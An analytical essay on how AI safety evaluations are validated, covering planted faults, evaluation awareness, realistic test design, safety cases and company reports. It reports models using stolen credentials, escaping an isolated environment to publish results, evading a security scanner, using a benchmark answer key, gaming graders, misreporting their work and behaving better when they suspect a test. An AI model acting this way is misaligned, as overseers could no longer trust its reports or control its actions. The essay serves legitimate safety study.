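One reply to the central objection is to build failures in several ways. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend this because nobody knows which kind of planted model best resembles future misaligned ones. A developer can also build a detector using some kinds and test it on a kind not used to build it. The result for the kind on which the detector performs worst deserves as much attention as the average, since a real fault might be of that kind. Variety has limits, though. AuditBench's main results all come from one base model, and testing across four construction methods will not reveal a flaw they all share.

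Natural incidents are a second source of known positives. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. In one, an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its own work, and OpenAI found 27 instances. In another, a model found access keys online, used them without permission, and then invented the figures it could not obtain, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

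Other developers could use cases like these to try their own monitors, but not to calculate a natural rate of misalignment. OpenAI warns that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models". The cases also include only failures that somebody noticed, so a monitor that catches all of them may still miss failures that are harder to notice.

Random audits reduce this bias. Suppose that a company's first detector correctly flags 160 misaligned actions, and that a random 5 percent sample of the activity it passed contains two more. That suggests about 40 misses in total, so the detector's sensitivity is about 160 ÷ 200, or 80 percent. With only two misses in the sample, the true figure could be from about 53 to 97 percent. Diario TI reports that OpenAI reviews its own 5 percent sample because it is still evaluating whether its probes can detect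 unfamiliar forms of misalignment. Faults that the later reviewers also fail to recognise remain uncounted.

Developers can also provoke failures in realistic tasks and check whether their safeguards detect them. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for situations where a model misbehaves, and has found models that used other people's credentials or removed checks that were blocking their progress. These failures are between planted and natural, since the agents choose the circumstances but nobody has trained the model to misbehave in them.

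The remaining reply is to claim less. A developer can say that its audit found 80 percent of a stated collection of planted faults, without claiming that it finds 80 percent of misalignment. Deciding whether to release a model still requires an estimate of how much misalignment the audit finds, and the developer should state how it assumes the two figures are related. Suppose it thinks that only half of badly misaligned models would resemble the planted ones, and that its audit would miss all the others. The audit's overall sensitivity is then 40 percent, and a pass lowers the estimated probability that the model is badly misaligned from 5 percent to about 3.1 percent, instead of to 1 percent. The figure of one half is a guess, but a developer that uses 80 percent without comment is making the most favourable guess, that all badly misaligned models would resemble the planted ones.

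## Whether results carry over from testing to real use

A test can measure the right danger, catch most planted failures and still mislead, because it records only what a system did under test conditions.

Real tasks often run longer than tests. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something unauthorised at each step will do so in about 2 percent of 20-step tests but about 86 percent of 2,000-step jobs. The chance per step may also rise as a job goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which a short test could not have shown.

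The tools and users in a test can also differ from those in real use. Nubank, a digital bank, tests changes to its customer-service agents on simulated customers. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a hundred simulated conversations take less than ten minutes, and they have exposed agents that failed to call their tools properly. But some of the tools return made-up responses in the simulation, so it can't fully show how an agent handles real ones. Nubank uses simulation to refine candidate agents and live results to decide which to deploy.

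A system may also recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The model need not be conscious; it only has to detect signs of a test and respond to them. It may behave well in response to signs that someone will check, or badly in response to signs that it is in a simulation where nothing has consequences. Awareness can also inflate a capability score. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 detected that some web-research questions looked like a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it.

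### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to read what a model writes and count how often it mentions testing. AISI did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026). Four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where each had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another language model played the user and made up the tools' responses. The researchers found no sabotage, but two of the Claude models often wrote that they might be in a test.

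| Model | Mentioned possible testing, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 Preview (a pre-release version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures count any mention of testing, even a hypothetical one, and the models often went on to treat the scenario as real. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning, so its score of zero is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test.

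Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but it did not necessarily notice testing half as often. When AISI asked the models directly whether transcripts came from tests or real use, Opus 4.5 Preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising the sabotage tests, by 2 to 3 percent in some settings.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models the same kind of question in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's other models.

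Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower bound on its awareness of tests, since it can notice a test and not say so. Asking the model whether it is being tested gives something closer to an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked probably won't spot it unasked. The upper bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues acknowledge nobody has tested.

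Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models examined, with an area under the curve above 0.7. Anthropic used another method of reading internal activity and found signs of recognition in about 26 percent of problems from a programming benchmark, 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, and under 1 percent of real conversations. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned testing in about 9 percent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who collected these figures, conclude that unspoken recognition is substantially more common than spoken recognition. That is probably right, but the figures come from different tests, so they don't show how large the difference is.

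Methods that read a model's internals need validating as much as any other detector. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created known cases of unspoken awareness by training an open model to add a marker to its final answer when it recognised a test, while keeping the marker and any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They conclude that these methods are not yet reliable detectors of unspoken awareness. They also point out that when a company reports that spoken awareness fell from one model to the next, readers can't tell whether the new model recognises fewer tests or just mentions them less often.

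### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The most direct evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. Training against scheming had reduced covert actions but also made models more aware of their situation. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

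Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude Opus 4.6. Upstox quotes the company as saying that when the model suspected a test, this had a "moderate effect" on its alignment-related actions, generally making them safer. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model, published in February 2026, nevertheless concluded that awareness of being tested was not hiding important alignment problems. It based this partly on better tests, work with the model's internals and the model's behaviour in pilot use.

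METR (2026) reviewed that report and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it might have missed more.

Evidence from later models has not settled the question. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model voiced awareness of being tested about 30 percent more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise more to extra refusals and their phrasing than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. By August 2026, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thought its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believed. The models could also be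 more aware of monitoring than researchers believed, in which case they might know where its gaps are.

Anthropic's August report still argued that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the company's alignment assessment. thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that awareness undermines the assessment much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The objection is right, because a check's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it catches, and those models have the most to gain from behaving well when tested. A moderate effect in a mostly sound model is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in one that isn't.

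### Making tests harder to recognise

Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the environment, such as a tool that gives implausible responses, from clues in the task itself, such as unusually high stakes. Testers can remove the first kind. To do so, AISI built a simulator that copies the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It then ran tasks from its staff's real Claude Code sessions through the simulator.

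When asked which of two sessions was simulated, the most accurate model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But all the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because these were more sensitive than the situations in AISI's ordinary work.

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still represent a model's behaviour despite this kind of suspicion, because a model that meets the same high-stakes tasks in real use should be just as suspicious there. The argument is sound for tasks that do arise in real use, but it does not apply to scenarios that nobody would encounter outside a test.

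AISI had built its simulator on Petri, an open-source auditing tool. The improved version, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), came out on 22 January with two measures to make tests more realistic. A classifier checks each step before the simulator takes it and triggers a rewrite if the step looks implausible. Anthropic's staff also rewrote the scenarios with more concrete background, because the simulator tended to generate unrealistic details when the instructions were vague.

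On Claude models, the rewritten scenarios alone cut spoken awareness by a median of 21.7 percent, the classifier alone by 37.2 percent, and the two together by 47.3 percent, which left about half of it. If the two measures worked independently, together they would cut it by about 51 percent, so their effects overlapped little. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness to fall too but had no firm evidence of how much.

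Anthropic made the scenarios less obvious by moving the planted opportunities for misbehaviour later and surrounding them with routine material, but some models then failed to notice the opportunities. Several models took less initiative in the new tests, which may only mean that they missed these opportunities, not that their behaviour improved. A more realistic test can therefore be less sensitive, and testers should check separately how often a model noticed its opportunity to misbehave.

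If testers improve scenarios by keeping those in which models don't mention testing, they may be selecting scenarios that models silently recognise as tests. AISI's simulator raises the same problem because it could return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again when a model became suspicious. Souly and colleagues expected the effect to be minor with current models because the simulator applied so little pressure.

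*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) takes the automation further with two techniques. In the first, the simulator drafts several possible actions, gets advice from a copy of the tested model on how to make them more realistic, and continues with the one that looks most like real use. The second runs the model inside software that imitates a real programming tool. Using both made tests more realistic than using either alone. However, a model could give bad advice to keep tests recognisable.

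Testers can avoid most simulation by starting from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. Reviewers look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each kind will be. After release, they measure the same rates in real traffic and compare them with the predictions. Few other tests allow such a direct check of whether their results carry over. The method works best for ordinary conversations, since a recorded conversation can't show how real tools would respond to an action the earlier model never took. It also doesn't cover tasks that people will give only to a more capable model.

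### Claims that survive a difference

Vishwarupe and colleagues start from the assumption that some difference between tests and real use will remain. They propose to measure it and to keep only the safety claims that survive it. For any behaviour,

evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in real use

In one example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and its developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10 percent of real cases. If other evidence suggests that the differential (the test rate minus the rate in real use) is −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 5 − (−20) = 25 percent, so the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it.

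An average score can't show whether a model behaves differently in testing than in real use, however many trials it covers. Suppose that half of the contexts in an evaluation look like tests and half look like real use. One model behaves well in all the contexts that look like tests and in none that look like real use, while another behaves well half the time in both. Both score 50 percent, but the first is far more dangerous after release. How a measured difference in behavior affects a claim depends on the kind of claim.

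| Claim | What survives |
|---|---|
| "The model can do this" | The claim holds for the conditions in which someone saw it happen |
| "The model does this 5 percent of the time" | At most a range for real use, if the direction of the difference is known |
| "The model does this less than 10 percent of the time" | The claim fails for real use if tests suppress the behaviour enough |
| Any claim where nobody can estimate the difference | A weakened claim, with a statement of what evidence is missing |

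In the proposed audit, the auditors first write down the exact claim and the model version. They build two sets of contexts, one like a test and one like real use, and run the same tasks in both. They then remove suspected clues one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour. In their report, they put the original claim beside the restricted one.

This method is useful because it would stop a company from turning "we saw no sabotage in our tests" into "the model does not sabotage". Its weak point is the second set of contexts, which imitate real use. If the model recognises the imitation, it will behave as it does in any other test, and the measured difference will be too small. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a model may detect features that people can't. If the auditors can't build a defensible imitation, the method leaves the claim undetermined.

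Records of real use avoid the question of whether test results carry over, but they arrive later. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models and found that tests overstated how often the models ignored warnings, so the differential was positive. A claim that the models would ignore warnings no more often in real use than in the test would have been correct, but nobody could have known that from the test alone.

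### Trial operation as evidence

A developer can get some of this evidence earlier by running a check on real work before anything depends on it. In such a trial, a detector scores live traffic without blocking anyone. Anthropic's second-generation classifiers scored a month of real traffic this way, which gave a far better estimate of unnecessary refusals than invented prompts could have.

A trial also shows whether people can keep up with the detector. Suppose a service handles 200,000 agent sessions a day and the detector flags 0.5 percent of them, or 1,000 sessions. If ten reviewers can each examine 50 a day, half the flags will go unread, and the detector's real sensitivity will be about half what it was in the laboratory.

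The trial should also confirm that the detector runs on everything it is supposed to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months, until April 2026. Comparing the number of conversations scored with the number that took place would have revealed the gap.

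A quiet trial does not establish the detector's sensitivity, because real dangers may be rare or absent while it runs. The developer still has to plant known failures and review a random sample of what the detector passed. The trial also doesn't show how attackers will adapt, since they have no reason to change their methods until the detector starts blocking them.

Limited access applies the same idea to a whole model. A developer lets a small group use the model under close monitoring, then widens access if nothing goes wrong. The rule of three shows how quickly access can reasonably expand. After a first stage without a failure, a next stage ten times as large could still bring up to about 30 failures, and one twice as large up to about six. The calculation assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, which is doubtful if the first group consists of employees and the next includes criminals.

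In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists reports from pilot use and automated monitoring of internal use as part of its primary evidence on alignment. Kumari reports that the company wants to keep arguments based on such evidence separate from its behavioural tests, so that both aren't undermined if the tests turn out to be unrealistic.

### When an old validation expires

A validation holds for a particular system in particular conditions. Li and colleagues had 20 questions for finding out whether a model could recognise tests. Questions that worked very well on one model could do little better than chance on another, and using a fixed set for every model lowered measured awareness by up to 0.08 in area under the curve. Someone who reused the old questions on a new model might conclude that it was less aware, when the questions just didn't work on that model.

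| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A new model, or further training of the old one | It may notice clues that the old one missed, or fail in new ways |
| New tools or wider permissions | The model can take actions that no test covered |
| Longer tasks | Small risks accumulate, and the model may lose track of its instructions |
| New groups of users | They may phrase requests differently or try to cause harm |
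| A new version of the detector, grader or threshold | The measured error rates belong to the old version |

Repeating every test after every change would be out of proportion to the risk. A developer can first run a small set of known failures and harmless controls through the changed system. If the results are clearly worse, the system needs full validation. Similar results give some reassurance about the faults in the set, but a new model may have faults that the old one did not.

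### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to a model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. It often kept trying to get around restrictions, where earlier models had usually stopped. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment to publish a result that it had been instructed to share only inside the company. In another, it evaded a security scanner that had blocked it.

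Many of OpenAI's safeguards checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to an unacceptable outcome. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer and added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

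Like the Hugging Face replay, this one is weak evidence about new failures, because OpenAI already knew about the incidents. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some cases were not a fair test. Improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, which is better evidence that the tests predict real behaviour, although OpenAI has not published figures for this.

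The company described all this on 20 July 2026, a week after its agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation that its misalignment monitors did not cover. A good record under monitoring in one part of the company did not prevent a failure in another part that lacked the same conditions.

One objection to trial operation is that it exposes people to a danger in order to learn about it. OpenAI replies that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so some failures will first appear in use. It argues that these failures should appear among a few monitored users, while the company can still pause the model, rather than after a wide release. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model supports this argument, because it found the failures before it expanded access.

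The case also shows the limits of the reply. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission after the model published its result, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The leak was a harmless improvement to a training technique, but withdrawal would have achieved very little if the model had published its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or instructions for a weapon. Trial operation suits failures that are common enough to show up early and mild enough to put right. If a harm can't be undone, there has to be evidence that the check works before the system is first exposed to real use.

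Realistic tests face a similar objection, since a perfectly realistic test without precautions could cause the harm it was meant to predict. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that current tests could become much more realistic without becoming much more dangerous. Testers can give agents goals that are unlikely to lead to serious harm, contain them in environments where harm is difficult, and avoid rewarding especially harmful actions. The break-ins during evaluations in 2026 suggest that containment is harder than the paper implies.

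Both replies also depend on somebody noticing when things go wrong. thezvi agrees that properly monitored pilot use is valuable but doubts that the monitoring is good enough. Models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

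## How much evidence a safety claim needs

After a test produces a score, someone has to argue from that score to a decision. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write this argument down in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The setting matters because a model that is safe for 50 vetted researchers to use may not be safe for everyone to use.

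*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to developing AI models as well as releasing them. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable. Test results alone can't establish this, because a test can estimate how often a safeguard will fail, but people still have to decide how many failures they will accept.

### A safety case for one safeguard

A simple safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it, the evidence used in the argument, and the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at hacking, and the developer claims that attackers will get seriously harmful help from the model no more than five times a month.

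The argument is a multiplication:

successful attacks = attempts × share the model fails to refuse × share of those that a classifier misses

For evidence, the developer has three numbers. Records from earlier models suggest 1,000 harmful attempts a month. The new model refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in a jailbreak test, so it fails to refuse 8.5 percent. A classifier that checks the model's answers misses 5 percent of the attacks that get past the model. The refusal rate is the one that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on its own set of hacking jailbreaks, and the other numbers are invented. They give

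1,000 × 0.085 × 0.05 = 4.25

successful attacks a month, which is within the limit. Whether the claim is true now depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | What a poor test could have hidden | Successful attacks a month |
|---|---|---|
| Real attackers are no more skilful than the testers | The model refuses only 59 percent of real attackers' requests | About 21 |
| The classifier's miss rate holds for attacks that got past the model | The developer measured it on easier attacks, and the true rate is 30 percent | About 26 |
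| Each attacker tries only once | Each of 1,000 attackers tries ten times | About 42 |
| The classifier checks every answer | It doesn't run on 2 percent of traffic | About 6 |

Each of these mistakes would break the limit, and the developer would have seen the same reassuring test results in every case. The 59 percent figure is realistic because the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused at that rate in OpenAI's test.

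The case could also fail because the test was too small. If the developer tested the classifier on 200 attacks and it missed ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 2.4 to 9 percent. At 9 percent, nearly eight attacks a month would succeed. The developer would need to test it on roughly 2,500 attacks to bring the top of the interval below the limit.

Writing the assumptions beside the claim makes it easier to see which evidence is missing. A developer could support the assumption about attackers' skill by hiring experts who adapt their attacks to the model. It could also confirm that the classifier runs on every answer. Neither check would improve the refusal rate, so a developer that reports only that number has little reason to do either.

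### What the written standards require

The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations in a full assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is true under the test conditions and doesn't come from a flaw in the method, such as a broken tool or leaked answers. It has external validity if the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. It is reproducible if other people get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions.

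The Code also requires up-to-date elicitation methods, to avoid underestimating a model and to make sandbagging less likely. In the hacking example, a test that used only old jailbreaks could have perfect internal validity and still fail on external validity and elicitation. Reproducibility is difficult for the most dangerous subjects, because a developer can't publish its questions about nerve agents for others to try.

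OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, deals more with the argument and with who has to accept it. OpenAI wants structured safety documents to be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

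The documents have to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* gives some of the details. Developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set levels of recognition that block further work. They should also stop automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide incriminating thoughts. Records of what agents did should be tamper-proof.

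The rules about who reviews a safety case may matter more. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account by 卜, someone who didn't write the case must look for holes in it, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run at once if someone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

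A written dissent is a good idea because it gives someone the job of finding the assumption that fails. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, likes the vetoes but would also give them to the board and to technical staff, so that they don't all belong to one level of management. He would count an attempt by a model to break the rules as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. This seems right, because near misses provide known failures for testing detectors at no cost to anybody outside. He also doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced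 system, though he thinks OpenAI should follow them anyway.

The guidelines cover training but not release, whether inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### Who has to prove what

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, put the burden of proof on the developer. They want regulators to require developers to list and justify every assumption behind their evaluations. Developers would publish both the assumptions and the justifications where that is safe, and independent experts would judge them. Development would stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger. It would also stop if the justifications were inadequate, even if the tests had found no such danger.

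A safety claim depends heavily on which assumptions the developer could justify. Barnett and Thiergart are moderately hopeful that developers could justify their assumptions about misuse by people, but pessimistic about the assumptions needed for AI systems that cause harm on their own.

| Assumption behind a reassuring result | Can developers justify it for misuse by people? | Can they justify it for AI acting on its own? |
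|---|---|---|
| The testers considered every route to harm | Perhaps, with help from experts | Much harder, because an AI system may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous one | Perhaps, if testers know the subject as well as attackers do | No clear way |
| The testers brought out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps, if testers have more access than the public | No clear way |

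Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart see no rigorous way to show that weaker abilities will give enough warning of dangerous ones. They think regulators could track what goes into making models more capable, provided developers report it honestly. Forecasters could also earn trust by being right repeatedly, but in 2024 nobody had such a record, and there may be few generations of models left in which to build one.

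If regulators had applied this rule strictly in 2024, they would have had to stop work on any high-risk system that might act dangerously on its own, since nobody could have justified the assumptions behind a safety claim. The proposal is therefore closer to a moratorium than its title suggests. The argument for it is that the developer picks the tests, knows how hard its staff tried and profits from the release, while an outsider can hardly disprove a safety claim if the developer hasn't disclosed its assumptions.

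The opposing view is that regulators shouldn't demand proof that the science can't yet provide. One reason is that this would delay useful systems. OpenAI accepted that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A complete halt would have blocked all of that work, while attackers would have kept using other tools.

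Another reason is that a developer asked for an impossible justification will still write something, an official will file it, and both will feel safer. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought AI companies were not nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as arguing that people need to look beyond rules and laws to the companies' culture, and adds that people determined to get around a rule will always find a way.

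Some opponents reject all outside rules. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, thinks the companies should manage any risks themselves, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is hard to justify when most of the harm would fall on other people.

The objections apply mainly to the automatic halt. Declaring assumptions takes little effort and would have exposed every weak point in the hacking example. Whether to halt when a justification is missing depends on what is at stake. If a week's delay costs $50 million in lost benefits and the feared disaster would cost $100 billion, the delay is worthwhile when the extra week of work cuts the chance of disaster by more than one in 2,000. People who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about whether a week of testing would reduce the risk that much, which depends on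 how good the tests are.

A developer can also partly remedy empty paperwork by writing down, before the test, which result would change its mind. If it can't name one, its justification isn't affecting its decision.

OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to Barnett and Thiergart's position. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its call for shared limits on AI capability, with developers required to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

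### When nobody can rule the danger out

OpenAI's practice with Astra falls between these positions. If tests can't show that a model is below a danger threshold, the company temporarily treats it as if it might be above. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused some work and began monitoring Astra's written reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

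Under OpenAI's approach, doubt about safety is enough to justify precautions, and the company can remove them if the doubt goes away. Waiting for proof of danger would have meant carrying on as before while collecting evidence, whereas insisting on proof of safety might have stopped work on Astra for good.

OpenAI handles single alerts in the same way. When its monitors flag a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covers, and that the security work caused significant costs and delays.

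The doubt about Astra was soon followed by evidence of danger. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known security flaws. Because the model might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. On this test, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

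OpenAI released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026), only 27 days after the first announcement. The finding did not prevent the release because, once OpenAI knew that Astra was dangerous without safeguards, it had to show only that the safeguards were good enough.

The safeguards had to stop criminals from misusing Astra and stop Astra itself from acting without permission. OpenAI cited a refusal rate of 91.5 percent and further layers of classifiers and monitoring as protection against criminals. To test the model's own behaviour, it gave agents very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests and on whether Astra recognised the trap.

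OpenAI was stricter in judging Astra's ability than in judging its safeguards. It counted doubt about the model's ability against the model, but it concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without saying how many successful attacks would have been too many. Requiring OpenAI to rule out any failure would be too strict, since no safeguard could pass. A stated limit, like the five attacks a month in the worked example, would have given outsiders something to check.

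Another weakness of the approach is that a model that repeatedly falls just short of showing a dangerous ability could stay under temporary precautions indefinitely. Tests can't fully rule out an ability, so doubt is much easier to resolve when a model really is dangerous. To avoid indefinite precautions, a developer has to decide how much doubt to accept, and OpenAI didn't specify an amount in its August announcement.

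### Whether company reports support their conclusions

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman criticized leading AI companies for weak elicitation and for not explaining how they got from their results to their conclusions.

| Company and subject | Evidence in the report | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on biological weapons (o3) | Strong results on four tests, with scores on three that matched or beat experts' | Why these scores did not indicate danger |
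| Google DeepMind on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | Any comparison with people |
| OpenAI on hacking (Deep Research) | 70 percent on professional-level challenges | What score would have indicated danger |
| Anthropic on biological weapons (Claude Sonnet 4) | Several tests, many with thresholds | What most of the thresholds meant and which tests decided the matter |

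A conclusion can be true even if a report doesn't support it. One commenter on the essay defended very high thresholds by arguing that the tests, unlike real work, didn't require long-term memory or learning on the job. This argument is reasonable, but it belongs in the report. Stein-Perlman also made an exception for Google DeepMind's hacking tests, where the scores were low enough to suggest that the conclusion was right.

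The complaint fits Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 less well, because the card gives reasons and also reports a good deal of evidence against them. Anthropic did not write a new Risk Report for the model because it judged that the model was no advance on Claude Mythos Preview. Yet Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, results to which Anthropic gave little weight. To justify skipping the report, a developer needs to show that the new model is no better than the earlier one at any dangerous task, and lower general ability doesn't show that.

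Anthropic had also rewritten its higher threshold for these weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could help people make and use them, and now covers models that could replace the rare experts such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that falls short of the new threshold might have met the old one. A reader who compares the verdict with last year's could therefore be falsely reassured.

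The card rates the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. In about 0.1 percent of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about how to satisfy a grader, against the intent of the task. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity in a sample of episodes. About 5 percent showed signs that the model was thinking about a grader, and about 0.5 percent showed signs that it was adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. These methods count different things and are uncertain, but Anthropic concedes that reading the model's written reasoning may not be enough. Other Claude models also did much of the investigating and scoring, so their errors may not be independent.

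The verdict on Opus 4.8 was stated with more confidence than the evidence justified, though this doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Outsiders can identify the overconfidence only because Anthropic published the evidence. A company that disclosed less would have been harder to criticise, so comparing companies by the number of faults in their reports can penalise those that disclose more.

OpenAI's account of Astra is convincing about the danger because it states the threshold and describes attacks that meet it. Its case that the safeguards are adequate is harder to follow because it states no limit. Companies can explain why a system is dangerous more easily than why its safeguards are adequate, so Stein-Perlman's request that they say what would change their minds matters most for their claims about safeguards.

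### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October and had designed it to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it acted without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

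Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from being lazy when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A developer that had measured only how many tasks the model finished might have seen its persistence purely as an improvement.

The case is good evidence that alignment tests can change a decision even when the change is somewhat bad for the company. The fault also arose naturally rather than being planted.

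Catching one fault provides very little evidence of how sensitive the tests are, and comparing a model with its predecessor can miss any fault the two share.

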